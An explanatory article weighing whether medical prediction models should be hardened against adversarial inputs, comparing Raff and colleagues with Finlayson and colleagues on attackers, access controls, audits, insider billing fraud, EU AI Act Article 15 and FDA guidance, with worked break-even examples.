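There is no documented deliberate attack on a health prediction model in use, so the share of inputs that are attacked could be zero, or attacks could be going unnoticed. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which experts carefully relabel a sample of inputs, to set a probable upper limit on this share. If staff check n random predictions and find no attack, the share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no attack in about 53 predictions would therefore rule out a share above 5.7% at that confidence level, and finding none in about 500 would rule out a share above 0.6%.

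But the auditors must be able to recognise an attack. They can compare an X-ray with a digital fingerprint stored when the scanner captured it, but re-examining a photograph of a borderline mole may not show whether it was altered. The average rate of alteration can also be low even when one clinic is dishonest. If one of 100 equally busy clinics alters half of its images, only 0.5% of all images are altered. An insurer would do better to sample each clinic separately and apply the stronger defence only where audits or complaints suggest a problem.

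The share of inputs that are attacked may also change once the defence is in place. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and 10% accurate under attack, while the hardened version is 92% and 60% accurate.

| Situation | Attacked share | Errors per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 5% | 92.5 |
| Hardened model, attackers carry on | 5% | 96 |
| Hardened model, most attackers give up | 1% | 83 |

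If 5% of inputs are attacked and attackers carry on after hardening, hardening looks like a mistake, because 5% is below the break-even share. Hardening reduces errors only if it discourages attackers. If it does, reviewers might later find that only 1% of inputs are attacked, conclude that hardening is unnecessary and remove it, after which the attacks could return. Reviewers should consider how many attacks an unhardened model would attract, which is even harder to measure than the current share. Attackers may also respond to hardening by trying more often, as some did in the experiments with planted clinical claims, and this would raise the share.

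### Securing the system instead of the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations have no immediate need for hardened models, because attacks are unlikely and other measures protect more reliably at lower cost. Someone with enough access to carry out a white-box attack on a medical image could usually alter the patient's record directly, which takes less effort and has the same result. Raff and colleagues also cite a study in which attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time under realistic uncertainty about the model, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything.

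The tests on medical images are less reassuring. Transfer attacks reduced one retinal model's accuracy to 0.01% when the substitute model used to create them had the same architecture. Most transferred attacks failed in the malaria audit, however, where the architectures differed.

The alternatives that Raff and colleagues propose change the system around the model:

- The operator requires registration or a security key before accepting an input.
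- Hand-written rules restrict when the system makes a prediction.
- The developer retrains the model regularly, for example every quarter, so that attacks built against an old version stop working.
- For training data, a digital signature on each example and its label reveals any later change to either.

Access controls lower q, the attacked share of inputs in the break-even rule. If attackers alter 60 of 1,000 inputs (6%, just above the break-even share of 5.7%) and a new login check stops 45 of them, the attacked share falls to 1.6%. Hardening the model as well would cause about 28 errors and prevent 7 or 8, so it would do more harm than good if all errors were equally serious. It would still be worthwhile if errors caused by attacks were ten times as harmful as other errors.

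Limiting what one prediction can trigger lowers k instead. An insulin pump could cap the dose it gives in response to a single reading, and an insurer could require a laboratory report before paying for an operation. If such a limit reduced k from 10 to 2, the break-even share would rise from 0.6% to 2.9%. These limits don't change the model's accuracy on honest inputs, though Raff and colleagues accept that extra checks inconvenience users and take work to build.

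They support the argument with eight cases, including one in which fraudsters fooled a Chinese government facial recognition system and stole $77 million. They think officials should have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys, which would have been safer than a better face model. They conclude that hardening helps most after thieves have stolen data or a model, and when a company distributes a model to users who can take it apart, as with an offline malaria app.

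The organisations that Raff and colleagues say should consider hardening include governments, suppliers to governments and companies whose models are built into other people's products. Many public health systems belong to one or more of these groups. The advice to most firms therefore doesn't automatically apply to a health ministry, even though Raff and colleagues think criminals currently have little to gain from attacking hospitals' models compared with using ransomware. They also based the likelihoods and costs in their risk table on judgement rather than measurement.

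### Fraud by people who are allowed in

A login check cannot stop an attack by a doctor who is authorised to use the system. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) base their case on such users in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. They describe medical fraud as a $250 billion industry and note that insurers increasingly use machine learning to decide which claims to pay. Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) adds that hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some were already investing in software to optimise it.

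Much of this behaviour falls short of fraud. The 2019 article describes a medical society's advice not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The society advised doctors to bill instead for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, so every code they submit is still true. The article also gives a hypothetical example of a doctor who is sure that a patient needs an opioid painkiller and adds particular phrases to the record so that the insurer's risk model approves it. Signatures and fingerprints would not catch either case, because nobody altered the data after it was recorded.

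Finlayson and colleagues expect cheating to become more technical as insurers add checks. If an insurer let a model approve skin surgery, dishonest doctors might first send photographs of other patients' moles. They might add invisible noise to the right patient's photograph only after the insurer started checking identities. If Finlayson and colleagues are right, ordinary security measures could create demand for adversarial attacks.

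Hospitals might also be unable to respond quickly, so a vulnerable model might remain in use long after an attack became practical. Finlayson and colleagues (2018) cite estimates that switching to a newer dictionary of diagnosis codes could cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years.

Some inputs can't be secured at the source. A health authority can't use a checksum to tell whether a survey answer is true, and a hospital can't secure the phone on which a patient types a message. A system that relies on such inputs has to tolerate false information, but comparing them with independent data, such as hospital admissions, may be a more appropriate way to harden it than adversarial training.

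Finlayson and his co-authors do not call for hardening every medical model. In their 2019 article, they warn that holding back useful algorithms until they are resilient might do more harm than good, and that existing defences materially reduce accuracy. In his FAQ, Finlayson calls adversarial attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare, well behind problems such as data that change over time. He also considered attacks on medical images unrealistic in 2019, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything.

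### What they disagree about

Raff and colleagues agree with Finlayson and colleagues that hardening reduces accuracy and that a developer should first ask who would gain from a wrong answer. They differ mainly over who the likely attacker is. Raff and colleagues mostly consider outsiders, whom access controls can stop, while Finlayson and colleagues are concerned with doctors, insurers and drug companies, who supply the data as part of their normal work.

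They also count different things as attacks. Finlayson includes choosing the most favourable of several genuine photographs, which may already be common. A broader definition raises the attacked share but doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for hardening, because adversarial training against tiny pixel changes does little about a well-chosen photograph. If the training helped with only one attack in ten, the average gain would fall from 50 points to 5, and the break-even share would rise from 5.7% to 37.5%. The billing evidence is therefore good evidence that people have a motive to attack, but it only weakly supports adversarial training as the defence.

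The remaining difference is about timing. Raff and colleagues want companies to include hardening in their long-term plans, since it will become more useful as easier routes of attack close. Finlayson and colleagues warn that early rules could lock hospitals into defences against the wrong threat, while late ones could leave them with systems that are hard to repair. A developer can reduce these risks cheaply by building a system that lets the hospital replace the model and keep the rest.

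For now, the argument is stronger for starting with access controls, limits and audits, and adding hardening where insiders profit from wrong answers, where users hold a copy of the model, or where one wrong answer could kill someone. Audits of insurance claims would test this approach best, because the motives for manipulation are strongest there and investigators can check many claims against other records.

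### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 15*). In the instructions for use, developers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

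The article sets no minimum accuracy, no perturbation budget and no rule for trading accuracy against robustness. A model with 95% accuracy on clean data and 10% under attack might be appropriate in a locked laboratory, and one with 92% and 60% for insurance claims. The developer has to justify the choice. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but the article doesn't specify what they should contain.

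*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises this lack of detail. The one international document on robustness that the EU had adopted gives only a general overview of ways to test neural networks. The paper calls for separate standards for particular uses, which would specify what performance must remain stable and what disturbances the system must withstand. Adversarial attacks probably matter when a forecast depends on reports from people who have reasons to lie, although the paper repeats a suggestion that such attacks may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

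Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules for image-based diagnosis in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* and similarly found that the current framework permits a wide range of technical measures that vary in effectiveness. Two hospitals could therefore buy compliant products with very different resistance to attack.

These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to another firm, CMS, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. A third firm, Freshfields, says one reason for the delay was that the technical standards developers need to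 show compliance would not be ready in time.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a change to medical device law that would leave only a few provisions of the AI Act applying to medical devices, according to Hogan Lovells. Taylor Wessing expected this separate revision to settle how device law and the AI Act fit together. A developer planning for 2028 therefore can't assume that Article 15 in its present form will apply to its device.

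### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses these risks mainly through its medical device reviews. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software includes data poisoning and evasion among the threats developers should consider, and recommends reporting performance for different patient groups. Its cybersecurity guidance, updated in June 2025, covers threat analysis, security testing and plans for fixing weaknesses after sale. US law requires some of these measures.

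Neither document sets a minimum accuracy under attack or a limit on how much clean accuracy a developer may give up to improve it. The FDA may have since revised either document, so developers should check for later versions.

### What a developer should report

Buyers can't apply the break-even rule unless they know how the model performed before and after hardening. Article 15 requires a developer to state the accuracy of the finished system, but not its accuracy without the defence. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists evidence that could help show compliance, including error rates, robustness test reports, security tests and alerts for unusual behaviour. Buyers also need to see these results side by side for the model with and without the defence.

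The figures below are for an invented service that reads 500 X-rays a day. The hardened version includes a detector that wrongly flags 2% of unaltered images. Each flagged image has to wait for a radiologist, so its result takes 30 minutes.

| Result | Ordinary version | Hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 92% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, patients over 75 | 88% | 80% |
| Sensitivity under a defence-aware attack | 5% | 55% |
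| Average response time | 0.2 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Slowest 1% of responses | 0.3 seconds | 30 minutes |
| False alarms from the detector per day | 0 | 10 |

The rule also works for sensitivity, if q is the share of X-rays from people with the disease that are attacked. Ignoring delay, the break-even share is 3.8% for all patients and 13.8% for those over 75, assuming that hardening helps both groups equally under attack. A hospital with mostly elderly patients might therefore reject a product that suits a general clinic, but it could not tell this from the overall figure. The developer should report specificity by group too, because hardening can increase the number of healthy people sent for further tests.

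The developer should also state how many patients each result is based on. If the test set included only 50 people over 75 with the disease, the apparent 8-point loss could be due to chance.

The report should state the attack's perturbation budget, the number of steps or attempts, and what the attacker knew about the model and the detector. It should count refused images separately. The clean and attacked results must come from the same version of the system with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report accuracy measured with a lenient detector and security measured with a strict one.

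In this example, 98% of patients get an answer in a fraction of a second and the rest wait half an hour, so the average response time of 36 seconds matches no patient's wait. To judge whether a delay could harm any patient, the buyer needs the slowest response times, both in normal use and under attack. The buyer can estimate how much staff time the detector will take from the number of false alarms per day. If a radiologist spends five minutes reading each flagged image, ten false alarms take up 50 minutes a day, which a large hospital could probably absorb but a clinic with a visiting radiologist could not.
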